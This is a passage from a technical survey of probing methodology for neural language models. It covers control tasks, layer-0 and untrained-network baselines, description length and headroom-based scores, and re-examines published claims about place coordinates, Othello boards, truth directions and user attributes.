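| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score within 0.3 points of each other on the real tags, but their scores on the random tags span almost 29 points. The large neural network can memorise nearly every word's label, so its score on real tags is weaker evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have relied on memorised words, but it doesn't prove that the probe did so.

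Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second. On random tags it scored 71.2% and 65.2%, so the probe was more selective on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in part-of-speech accuracy may come from words being easier to recognise there, rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

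*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language, because they always give a word the same label and so remove ambiguity. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves them for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probed model had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. This makes sense, because a probe can't memorise a word's label unless it can tell the word apart from others.

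### Lemmas and parts of speech

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied control tasks to 25 models in six languages. Their probes predicted a word's lemma (its base form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. In English, linear probes identified the lemma with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in early layers and lower accuracy in later ones. But selectivity was close to zero in all layers, and Li and Subramani attribute the high early accuracy mostly to surface correlations.

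Near-zero selectivity is unsurprising here, because predicting lemmas is almost a control task itself. Most word forms have only one lemma, and the probe has to learn from labelled examples which output class goes with each word. If it does equally well on random labels, the activations contain the word's identity, since the probe needs it for both tasks. The result doesn't support the claim that the network groups words by lemma in some more abstract way.

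Inflection gave the opposite pattern, with accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 throughout the English models and selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. The probes therefore didn't just memorise a label for each word. They could still have relied on word forms, because endings such as "-ed" and "-ing" reveal much of a word's inflection and recur across thousands of words.

A part-of-speech study shows why high selectivity can't replace a layer-0 baseline. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) probed layer 30 of Llama-3-8B through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a long list of features, most of them zero.

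| Input to the part-of-speech probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse features, random label for each word | 0.54 |
| Sparse features, real labels | 0.88 |
| Layer 0 | 0.88 |
| Layer 30 | 0.92 |

Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 34-point gap between real and random labels that lexical identity plays a minor role. The layer-0 score suggests otherwise. A layer-0 probe has to give "drink" the same tag in "to drink" and "the drink", yet it is right 88% of the time, the same as the probe on sparse features. Words with the same part of speech tend to have similar vectors, so a probe can generalise from one to another when the labels are real, but not when they are random. The control task therefore rules out rote memorisation, but the probe could still be using each word's vector to predict its usual tag.

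The 4-point gain in accuracy from layer 0 to layer 30 is a better measure of what context adds to the probe's accuracy. The error rate falls by a third, which is a real improvement on a task where most words have one usual tag.

### How long words remain readable

A probe on a deeper layer can use individual words as a shortcut only if that layer retains the identity of each token. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) provides some evidence that deeper layers partly discard it. The paper matched hidden states to the closest vectors in the embedding table and found that from about layer 8 these matches no longer clearly identified a token. But a hidden state can move far from its original vector and still contain the token's identity in another form that a trained probe can learn to read.

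Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recover the input token at every depth. Accuracy started high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. In Li and Subramani's lemma results, average accuracy in Turkish fell from 0.95 to 0.25 with depth, while in Russian and Chinese it stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 in the later layers.

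Choosing a middle layer doesn't prevent a probe from relying on word forms. Rizwan and colleagues also compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shared many of its words but meant something else. At every depth, the sentence's hidden state was sometimes closer to that of the sentence with shared words than to that of the paraphrase. These errors were most common around the middle, where individual tokens were hardest to recover. A probe for harmful requests at layer 20 could therefore be responding to words like "bomb", even if another probe can't reliably recover every token there.

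One precaution is to keep the test words out of the training data. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) does this by splitting its data into three groups with no query words in common. This prevents a probe from memorising particular words, but the probe can still generalise from similar word vectors, as the earlier results on verb tense showed, so a layer-0 baseline is still needed.

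### What a rise from layer 0 shows

The network computes its hidden states from the layer-0 vectors, so if a later layer scores higher with the same pooling, the layers in between have made existing information easier for a linear probe to read. They must have done this by combining tokens or transforming their vectors, which could involve understanding the text or something much simpler, such as detecting word pairs or counting tokens.

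*How Much is Left?* (2026) probed Qwen3-4B for the number of tokens it had yet to write in its answers to maths problems. The probe's error was high at layer 0, fell through the middle of the network and levelled off at around 80 tokens. The paper correctly concludes that the signal is not a property of the current token alone. But a single layer-0 vector in this model also contains no information about how much the model has already written, so some of the improvement after layer 0 may come from information about the token's position. Adding position to the baseline would show how much.

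A rise in accuracy after layer 0 also doesn't show that the information is specific to the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would derail its responses. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.866 at the best layer. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that generated none of the responses, reached 0.72 on the same labels. A probe on another model given the same prompts can therefore achieve more than a third of the rise, probably because the derailing prompts were more ambiguous.

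Comparing the best of many layers with layer 0 also favors the best layer, because some layers score well by luck. *Character Information in Language Models* avoids this by choosing the layer on two groups of words and testing it on the third. Choosing the layer with the highest test score instead would have added between 0.001 and 0.019 to accuracy, depending on the task. This is small compared with most of the gains above, but it matters when a probe beats layer 0 by only 0.01 or 0.02.

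If probe accuracy does not rise after layer 0, the later layers may still have done relevant work. Accuracy may already be close to its maximum at layer 0, or the later layers may have added new information while making the original words harder to decode. Conditional probing addresses the second problem by giving the probe both layer 0 and a later layer, then measuring the gain over layer 0 alone.

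## Tagging, sentiment and location probes on untrained networks

The layers above layer 0 can raise a probe's score even without training, because a network with random weights also passes information between tokens. Training can therefore account only for how much higher the probe scores on the trained network than on an untrained one.

### What "untrained" can mean

An untrained baseline can randomise all the weights or, as a stricter test, keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the weights above them. A third version re-initialises a single transformer layer and leaves the rest unchanged. If the probe's score falls, the layer's learned weights mattered, but perhaps only because the later layers now receive inputs unlike those they had in training.

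*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the study of neural networks, lists other options, including partly trained checkpoints and random rotations of the activations. Partly trained checkpoints show when in training a score rises. A random rotation R can't serve as a baseline for a linear probe's accuracy because w·(Rh) = (Rᵀw)·h, so a probe on the rotated activations can match any probe on the originals. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons.

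Another option is to shuffle a trained network's weights. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong forum post, uses a "reset" copy of LLaMA-2-13B, made by permuting the numbers within each weight matrix. The copy keeps the range of weight sizes that training produced but loses the arrangement of the weights.

Untrained networks with different random weights may score differently. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, report results for two. On one tagging task, the two networks' scores differed by 0.1 points when the probe was trained on all the labelled data and by 1.1 points when it was trained on 1% of it. A one-point lead over a single untrained network could therefore be luck, so it makes sense to test several.

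### How random layers preserve words and their order

Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. The cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of dimensions, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of BERT-base. When each word has its own random vector, a probe can therefore learn a label for each word almost independently. Zhang and Bowman trained probes on random word vectors with all the labelled data, and the probes gave 90.2% of words the right part of speech, compared with 89.9% for giving every word its most frequent tag.

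Multiplying a vector by a large random matrix changes its direction but roughly preserves its length. If W has m rows, and its entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/m, the expected value of ‖Wx‖² is ‖x‖². This also applies to the difference between two word vectors, so words that were far apart stay far apart. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, which helps preserve the original word vector in later layers.

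Recurrent networks record word order even without training. Leaving out the nonlinear steps, the state after word t is h_t = W x_t + U h_{t−1}, which expands to

h_t = W x_t + UW x_{t−1} + U²W x_{t−2} + …

The current word passes through W, the previous one through UW, and the one before that through U²W. These matrices map the same word to different directions, so the effect of "dog" on the state depends on how many words ago it appeared. If U shrinks vectors, older words affect the state less, and the most recent ones are the easiest to recover.

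An untrained transformer should preserve less word order. Its weights usually start small, so all attention scores are close to zero and each token receives a nearly even average of the tokens it can attend to. Each token's state is then roughly its own word vector plus a bag of words for its context.

### How random layers make combinations readable

Random layers can also help a linear probe predict labels that depend on combinations of features. Suppose a review is negative if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "bad". If a is 1 when "not" occurs and b is 1 when "bad" occurs, and each is 0 otherwise, then the label is the XOR of a and b. A threshold on a weighted sum of a and b can get at most three of the four cases right.

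Now add one neuron with arbitrary weights, n = max(0, 0.8a + 0.5b − 0.6).

| a ("not") | b ("bad") | n | 1.8a + b − 4n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum that a linear probe can compute, and it equals the XOR in every case. The neuron's exact weights don't matter much. Any neuron works if its response to both words together differs from the sum of its responses to each word alone, where every response is measured relative to the neuron's value when neither word is present. A wide random layer has many such neurons for many pairs of features.

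A layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs (1,000 features form 499,500 pairs). *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives a construction in which each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and responds when at least two of them are on. Together, the neurons give every pairwise AND with a small error. The construction sets its thresholds deliberately, so an untrained layer would probably give noisier combinations.

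Engineers have long used this effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network fixed and train only a classifier on its states. The classifier must learn from labelled examples which combinations are useful.

### Tagging with more and less labelled data

Zhang and Bowman measured how much an untrained network's score depends on the number of labelled examples. They trained LSTMs on several tasks, including translation and language modelling, and compared them with untrained LSTMs. The probe was a small neural network that received the LSTM's state for one word and predicted the word's tag. They tested it on a set of 45 part-of-speech tags and a set of 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with the words around it and so depend more on context.

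The table compares the first layer of an untrained network with that of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Labelled data for the probe | Part of speech: untrained (%) | Part of speech: trained (%) | Margin | Supertags: untrained (%) | Supertags: trained (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
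| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

With all the data, choosing each word's most frequent supertag is right 71.6% of the time. The untrained network improves on this by 13.8 points and the trained one by 21.4, so the untrained network achieves nearly two thirds of the trained network's gain. With 1% of the data, or about 400 sentences, the untrained network does worse than choosing each word's most frequent tag on both tasks.

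Zhang and Bowman suggest that, given enough data, the probe identifies the neighbouring words from the state and memorises which tag goes with each arrangement of them. To test this, they trained probes to name a word a few positions away, out of about 1,000 candidates. Probes on the untrained networks did better than those on any trained network. The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore can't come from storing neighbouring words more exactly, and Zhang and Bowman conclude that these networks had learned real syntactic features.

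The amount of labeled data can determine whether a trained network scores above or below an untrained one. With all the labels, an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) scored 91.8% on part-of-speech tagging, 1.9 points below the untrained network. With 1% of the labels, it scored 80.1%, 5.6 points above the untrained network.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure takes the whole learning curve into account. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = ½, 3 bits for p = ⅛, and about 0.01 bits for p = 0.99.

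The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the cost must also include the effort of learning it. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits a small first block of labels with a fixed code, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides train the same probe on this block, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the data run out. With blocks ending at items t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

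L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | activations),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i items. A probe that learns quickly from the activations makes the total shorter. A second version of the method counts the cost of sending the probe's weights directly, and Voita and Titov found that the two mostly agree.

They compared ELMo with a copy that kept ELMo's trained word vectors but had random matrices above them. The tasks use the edge-probing format, in which the probe receives only the vectors of one or two marked spans of text. The table gives results for the first layer above the word vectors.

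| Task | Accuracy: trained (%) | Accuracy: random layers (%) | Kilobits: layer 0 | Kilobits: random layers | Kilobits: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relation between nouns | 75.2 | 69.1 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

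Part-of-speech probes reach 97.8% accuracy on trained layers and 95.7% on random ones, but the description for the random layers is 53% longer. Voita and Titov argue that description length reveals differences that don't show up in accuracy.

Part of this contrast is a matter of scale, however. The error rate nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%, which is a larger relative change than the one in description length. Across all seven tasks, random layers raise the error rate and the number of bits by similar proportions on average. One likely reason is that the last block contains half the labels, so the total description length depends heavily on how well the probe does once it has plenty of data.

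Description length has a clearer advantage when accuracy ranks two tasks in the wrong order. On ELMo's layer 0, Voita and Titov's probe was right on 96.3% of randomly assigned word labels and 93.7% of real part-of-speech tags, which makes the random labels look better encoded. Description length reverses that ranking, with 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real tags.

### Testing a probe against 100 untrained networks

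*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The title refers to a similar result in a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests they ran.

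The paper proposes a test that compares a trained network with many untrained ones. First, train a probe on the trained network and record its score, T_obs. Then draw B untrained networks, train the same kind of probe on each, and record their scores, T₁ to T_B. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of untrained networks with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

With 100 untrained networks (B = 100), the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. For p to be below 0.05, at most four of the untrained networks can match the trained one.

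| Label | Network | What the baseline randomises | Result against 100 untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT-base | All weights | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT-base | All weights | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | All layers above the trained word vectors | Final layers better, Z about 25 |

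**Sentiment.** Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. But no layer was significantly better than the untrained networks at the 0.05 threshold, because at least five of the 100 untrained networks matched the trained one at each layer. The trained network's lead grew towards the later layers, so a larger sample might show a difference.

This result is surprising because the baseline's word vectors were also random, and trained ones should help with only about 900 training sentences. It may not hold for other models, since the sentiment probe on Qwen-2.5-7B clearly beat word counts.

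**Parts of speech.** The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no part-of-speech information. Much of this information is available from the words themselves and survives the random layers. But the result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Bowman's, because their trained network led by 20 points with a similar number of sentences. The two studies used different networks and probes, and it's unclear which difference matters.

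**Place coordinates.** A ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) predicted each place's coordinates from the average activation over its name. R² was about 0.45 with the trained word vectors alone and fell to about 0.38 by the last of the random layers. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones.

Z is the number of standard deviations by which the trained score exceeds the average of the untrained ones. A Z of 25 is very unlikely to be luck, but the margin can still be small. If the untrained scores had a standard deviation of 0.004, for example, the margin in R² would be only 0.10. Layer 0 is the stronger baseline here and beats the random layers by about 0.07, so the margin over layer 0 would be only about 0.03.

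The test also needs a correction when researchers apply it to many layers. An untrained network has up to a 5% chance of passing at any one layer. Over BERT-base's 12 layers, this would give a 46% chance of at least one false positive if the layers were independent, though they are correlated. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Reaching a p-value that low would take at least 239 untrained networks, so 100 are not enough.

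### Repeated items in the test data

The choice of test items also affects how much better a probe does on a trained network than on an untrained one. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data. A probe can get these right by remembering their labels, and an untrained network preserves words well enough for that. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the items that a probe could memorise, then compared BERT with a copy whose weights were all random, using a small neural network as the probe.

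| Task | Items removed (%) | BERT (%) | Random BERT (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 84.3 | 48.8 | 35.5 |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 86.9 | 86.6 | 57.3 | 29.3 |
| Semantic role | 32.1 | 80.3 | 51.1 | 29.2 |
| Relation between nouns | 3.4 | 65.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68.0 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 6.7 |

The reported drops imply that removing repeated items more than doubled the part-of-speech margin, from about 14 points. But repetition doesn't explain every small margin. The random copy still comes within 7 points of BERT at predicting whether two words are grammatically linked.

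Repetition also can't explain why Voita and Titov found a margin of only 6 points on relations between nouns, because few items in that dataset repeat. A more likely reason is that their baseline kept the trained word vectors, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised them. The two studies also used different networks and pooled the words in a span differently.

The 97.1% figure is puzzling. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define it as the share of test words that occur in the training data with only one tag. Giving every word its most frequent tag should tag all of these words correctly, and some others, but Zhang and Bowman got only 89.9% that way on the same treebank. The filter may have removed every word that occurs in the training data, whatever its tags.

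If so, the 35.5-point margin mostly concerns new words. In the random copy, a new word's vector has no useful relation to the vectors of familiar words unless they share word pieces. In trained BERT, it is close to the vectors of similar words, so part of the margin probably comes from the word vectors rather than from the layers above them. A layer-0 probe on the same filtered items would show how much, but Ray Choudhury and Kalra don't report one.

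They also question whether description length is needed for datasets this large. They argue that, with a simple probe, the length of the model's description depends only on the number of weights and examples, so it would be the same for both networks. But the total also includes the bits needed to encode the labels given the activations, and that number differs between networks.

### The objection that probes only use neighbouring words

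Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that higher probe accuracy on a trained network than on an untrained one can't establish that the trained network encodes linguistic structure. Their alternative explanation is the context-only hypothesis, that the probe learns the task only from the identities of the neighbouring words. A study that claims to have found structure should be able to reject this hypothesis.

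They show that trained networks contain enough information for it to be plausible. Given a single BERT vector and 8,282 candidate words, their probe identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time at the best layers. Accuracy was 24.2% for words two positions away. At layer 0, it was about 12% or less for any neighbour.

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that an untrained network may not be the right control because, although it also carries information about neighbouring words, it may do so in a less useful form than a trained network. Training could compress the context better, or preserve more of the words that matter for the task. A probe on the trained network would then score higher even if the network had learned no syntax.

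Zhang and Bowman's recall test is evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, since their untrained networks were better than trained ones at identifying neighbouring words but worse at tagging. However, Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that identifying a word approximately can be almost as useful as identifying it exactly. For example, a vector might reveal that the previous word was some form of "walk" without revealing which form.

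The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. If a vector indicates that the previous word is an article, and does so even for articles missing from the probe's training data, many linguists would call that grammatical information. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that the field has not clearly defined the difference between extracting structure and learning the task.

They also tested the idea that a probe trained on little data can succeed only if the representation already contains the structure. Their probe predicted the type of grammatical link between two words. With up to 1,024 training examples, it did better on BERT's layer 0 than on layer 6, the best layer on the full data. Zhang and Bowman, who compared trained networks with untrained ones rather than layers of the same network, found that little data favoured the trained networks.

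Vector size explains some of this. ELMo's word vectors have 512 numbers and its later layers have 1,024. Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each word vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information but matches the size of the later layers. The original word vectors scored lower than ELMo's first layer at every amount of data, while the doubled vectors scored higher than that layer with up to 2,048 examples. With all the data, the doubled vectors scored 72.9% and the first layer 85.7%. This supports Wieting and Kiela's advice to match vector sizes, especially when labels are scarce.

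Researchers can also compare which words a probe relies on in trained and untrained networks. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) ran 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as predicting a noun's case or a verb's tense. Probes on randomly initialised models were significantly less accurate. The researchers then masked words at different positions to measure how much each position contributed to the probe's accuracy. In XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, the words before the target contributed 27.0% and those after it 18.6%, while the untrained models showed no such asymmetry. Training had therefore changed which parts of the context the probe could use, although a probe that only identified neighbouring words might show the same pattern.

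### What a lead over an untrained network leaves unexplained

When a probe scores higher on a trained network than on a wholly random one, trained word vectors can account for part of the difference. In Zhang and Bowman's tests with 1% of the labels, a probe on trained word vectors tagged 89.7% of words correctly, compared with 79.1% for a probe on random vectors. Neither probe had access to the surrounding words.

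Trained word vectors also group words by topic. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) defined 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, by 50 words each. They separated each concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary using only the signs of the numbers in four models' embedding tables, with an average AUROC of at least 0.995. The scores may be somewhat high, because they seem to have chosen which dimensions to use with the same words they tested. Still, a probe for emotion or location on a trained network could use such groupings to beat one on a fully random network, even if the trained layers after the embeddings contributed nothing.

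Keeping the trained word vectors in the baseline removes this explanation, but the layers above them also learn associations during training. A trained layer could combine "San" and "Francisco" and add features shared with other words that often occur near the name, such as "California". A probe could estimate coordinates from those features, which random layers couldn't add. The probe's higher accuracy on trained layers would then be an effect of training, but it wouldn't show that the model represents a map.

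Comparing a probe with an untrained baseline also does little to rule out that the probe relies on a surface feature that correlates with the labels. Training may make a phrase such as "how to" easier to read from the last token than it is in a random network. A probe for harmful prompts could then beat every untrained network while detecting only that phrase.

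## Four published probing claims scored between a floor and a ceiling

Garg tested for surface features directly by using classifiers on the text itself to re-score four well-known claims about what language models represent: where places are, the state of an Othello board, whether a statement is true, and who the user is.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

To define the floor and ceiling exactly, let T be the label, I everything the model received, and O a restricted part or simple description of it, such as the spelling of a place's name. For a continuous label,

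floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the label once we know O. The floor is therefore the R² of the best possible predictor that uses only O, and the ceiling is the R² of the best possible predictor that uses all of I. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

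U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is 0 for a probe that scores at the floor, 1 for one at the ceiling, and negative for one below the floor.

Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells and partly on sequencing depth, which determines the measurement noise. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Depth alone gave 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, while the ceiling was about 0.97 on both. The probe therefore recovered a similar share of the headroom on each dataset (U = 0.57 and 0.52), despite the difference in R².

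### Two ways for headroom to vanish

Suppose the label depends on O and on a hidden variable Z, which the model has to infer from the rest of its input, X. The headroom is then

E[Var(E[T | O, X] | O)] / Var(T),

which measures how far the best prediction moves once X is available. It can shrink to zero for two reasons.

**Weak target sensitivity** means that the label barely depends on Z. Knowing Z exactly would then hardly improve the prediction, so the floor is close to the ceiling. If L is the steepest rate at which T changes with Z for a given O, the headroom is at most E[L² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T).

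**Weak identification** means that the input X reveals little about Z. The ceiling then falls towards the floor, even if the label depends strongly on Z. If Z can move the label by at most M, the headroom is at most M² · MI / (2 Var(T)), where MI is the information that X carries about Z beyond O.

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of 32 simulated studies. Each study reports an effect xᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that the transformer never receives. The probe's label is the total precision of the studies,

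T = log Σ 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²).

Here O is the list of sampling variances, X is the list of reported effects, and Z is τ². Because the simulation's rules are known, the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. The table compares the largest transformer on data like its training data and on data dominated by sampling noise.

| | Original data | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
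| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the headroom fell by more than half, mostly because the noisier effects carried less information about τ². Garg concludes that the data became less informative and that the representation did not get worse.

The transformer's error in estimating the overall effect still rose on the new data, from 3% above that of a reference estimator that knows τ² to about double the reference's error. No model could fully match that reference, but U for one internal quantity can stay level while the model's output gets worse.

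### Scores for the four claims

For the language-model claims, the ceiling is usually unknown, because predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive U. The floor is estimated with a text classifier, and if a better classifier would score higher, the estimated floor is too low and U is too high. The U values are therefore approximate.

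| Label | Input to the floor | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places (R²) | Spelling of the name | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places (R²) | Spelling of the name | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places (R²) | Spelling of the name | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello, black/white/empty | Moves without flips | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, mine/theirs/empty | Moves without flips | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
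| Truth, transfer from numbers to translations | Wording | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | Wording | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | Wording | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

Paired numbers are for Llama-2 7B and 70B. Rows not marked R² give accuracy. Both Othello rows are for linear probes.

### Place coordinates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2 and trained linear probes on the last token to predict latitude and longitude. They took the high scores as evidence that the model has basic ingredients of a world model.

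Garg's floor uses counts of two- to four-character sequences in the name. It reaches 0.61 for the world, probably because spelling reflects the local language. The probes still recover 70% to 77% of the headroom above that floor, so spelling learned from the probe's training set can't account for most of it.

For New York City, a baseline that uses only the spelling of the names scores higher than the smaller model's probe. The larger model's probe scores 0.36, which is within the floor's confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Many of these names contain a borough or a number. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of individual cities, since their largest model did relatively well on New York. Garg points out that a larger model might also just make better use of the names.

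Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised a different worry. If a model had a separate feature for each country, a probe could learn one latitude and longitude per country and put every place at its country's centre. The model would then represent only which country each place is in, and the geometry would come from the probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct location than the place itself. Chance is 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model represents location. In New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance.

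### The Othello board

In Othello, each move places a disc and flips any opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board. They then probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty.

Their best linear probe had an error of 20.4%, against 26.7% for the best one on an untrained network, an improvement they called marginal. Their best nonlinear probe had an error of 1.7%, against about 25% on the untrained network. The nonlinear result was their main evidence that the trained network represents the board.

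Garg's floor predicts the board as if no disc were ever flipped. For each square, it uses whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how long ago. Its accuracy of 0.80 is higher than that of any probe on the untrained network, so it is the harder baseline to beat. The gap between this floor and a perfect score is due entirely to flips.

The linear black/white probe falls below the floor, with a U of −0.30, but two choices in the comparison exaggerate the shortfall. The floor came from boosted trees, and with a linear floor of 0.76, U rises to −0.07. Garg also trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' best linear probe was 79.6% accurate, about level with the floor. The linear result therefore gives no evidence that the network tracks flips, but it doesn't show that the network does worse than disc placement.

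Training data matters for the nonlinear probe too. Garg's version scored 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom. The original probe scored 98.3%, which the same formula converts to about 91% of the headroom, although the two studies tested on different games.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes each disc relative to the player about to move, as "mine" or "theirs". With these labels, a linear probe reaches 0.99 and recovers 92% of the headroom. The low linear score came from probing for absolute colour, which is the XOR of the relative label and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can compute an XOR.

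### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that true and false statements lie along a linear direction in a model's activations. Garg's floor, which uses words, word pairs and short runs of characters, scores near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. But it reaches 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 on statements that one is smaller. A word pair such as "than ninety" shows that the second number is in the nineties, and a statement that another number is larger is then usually false. High probe accuracy within these two datasets is therefore no evidence that the model represents truth.

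Transfer to another dataset is a harder test. Probes trained on both number datasets and tested on Spanish–English translations scored 0.97, while the text classifier was at chance. Probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated translations scored 0.96 and 0.99, compared with a floor of 0.50.

However, a text classifier trained only on statements about numbers learns hardly any words that help it classify translations. Beating it shows that the probe didn't learn its answer from wording in the training set, but a comparison with chance would have shown this almost as well. The probe could still be using some other property that the datasets share, such as how predictable a statement is.

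Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" alone went much worse. The text classifier got every answer wrong, because wording that predicts truth in one dataset predicts falsehood in the other. The probe on the 13B model was right only 7% of the time, so it had apparently learned something close to "the first number is bigger". The probe on the 70B model was right 55% of the time. Garg doesn't compute U when a floor is far below chance, since merely avoiding the classifier's mistakes would then raise a probe's score.

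### Attributes of the user

Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, and the floor, built from word and character counts, scored 0.92 to 0.98. All four probe scores fall within the floor's confidence intervals.

Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording reflects the attribute by design. The floor was just as high when Garg used only the user's messages. It dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90 when the classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, so the classifier had relied partly on the style of the model that wrote them.

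U is of little use here, because with a headroom of only 0.02 to 0.08, tiny differences in accuracy produce large differences in U. On education, a probe about one point below the floor gets a U of −0.24. These conversations can't show whether the model represents its user, because such a representation could raise accuracy only slightly above the floor.

### Measuring the gain when the probe has both inputs

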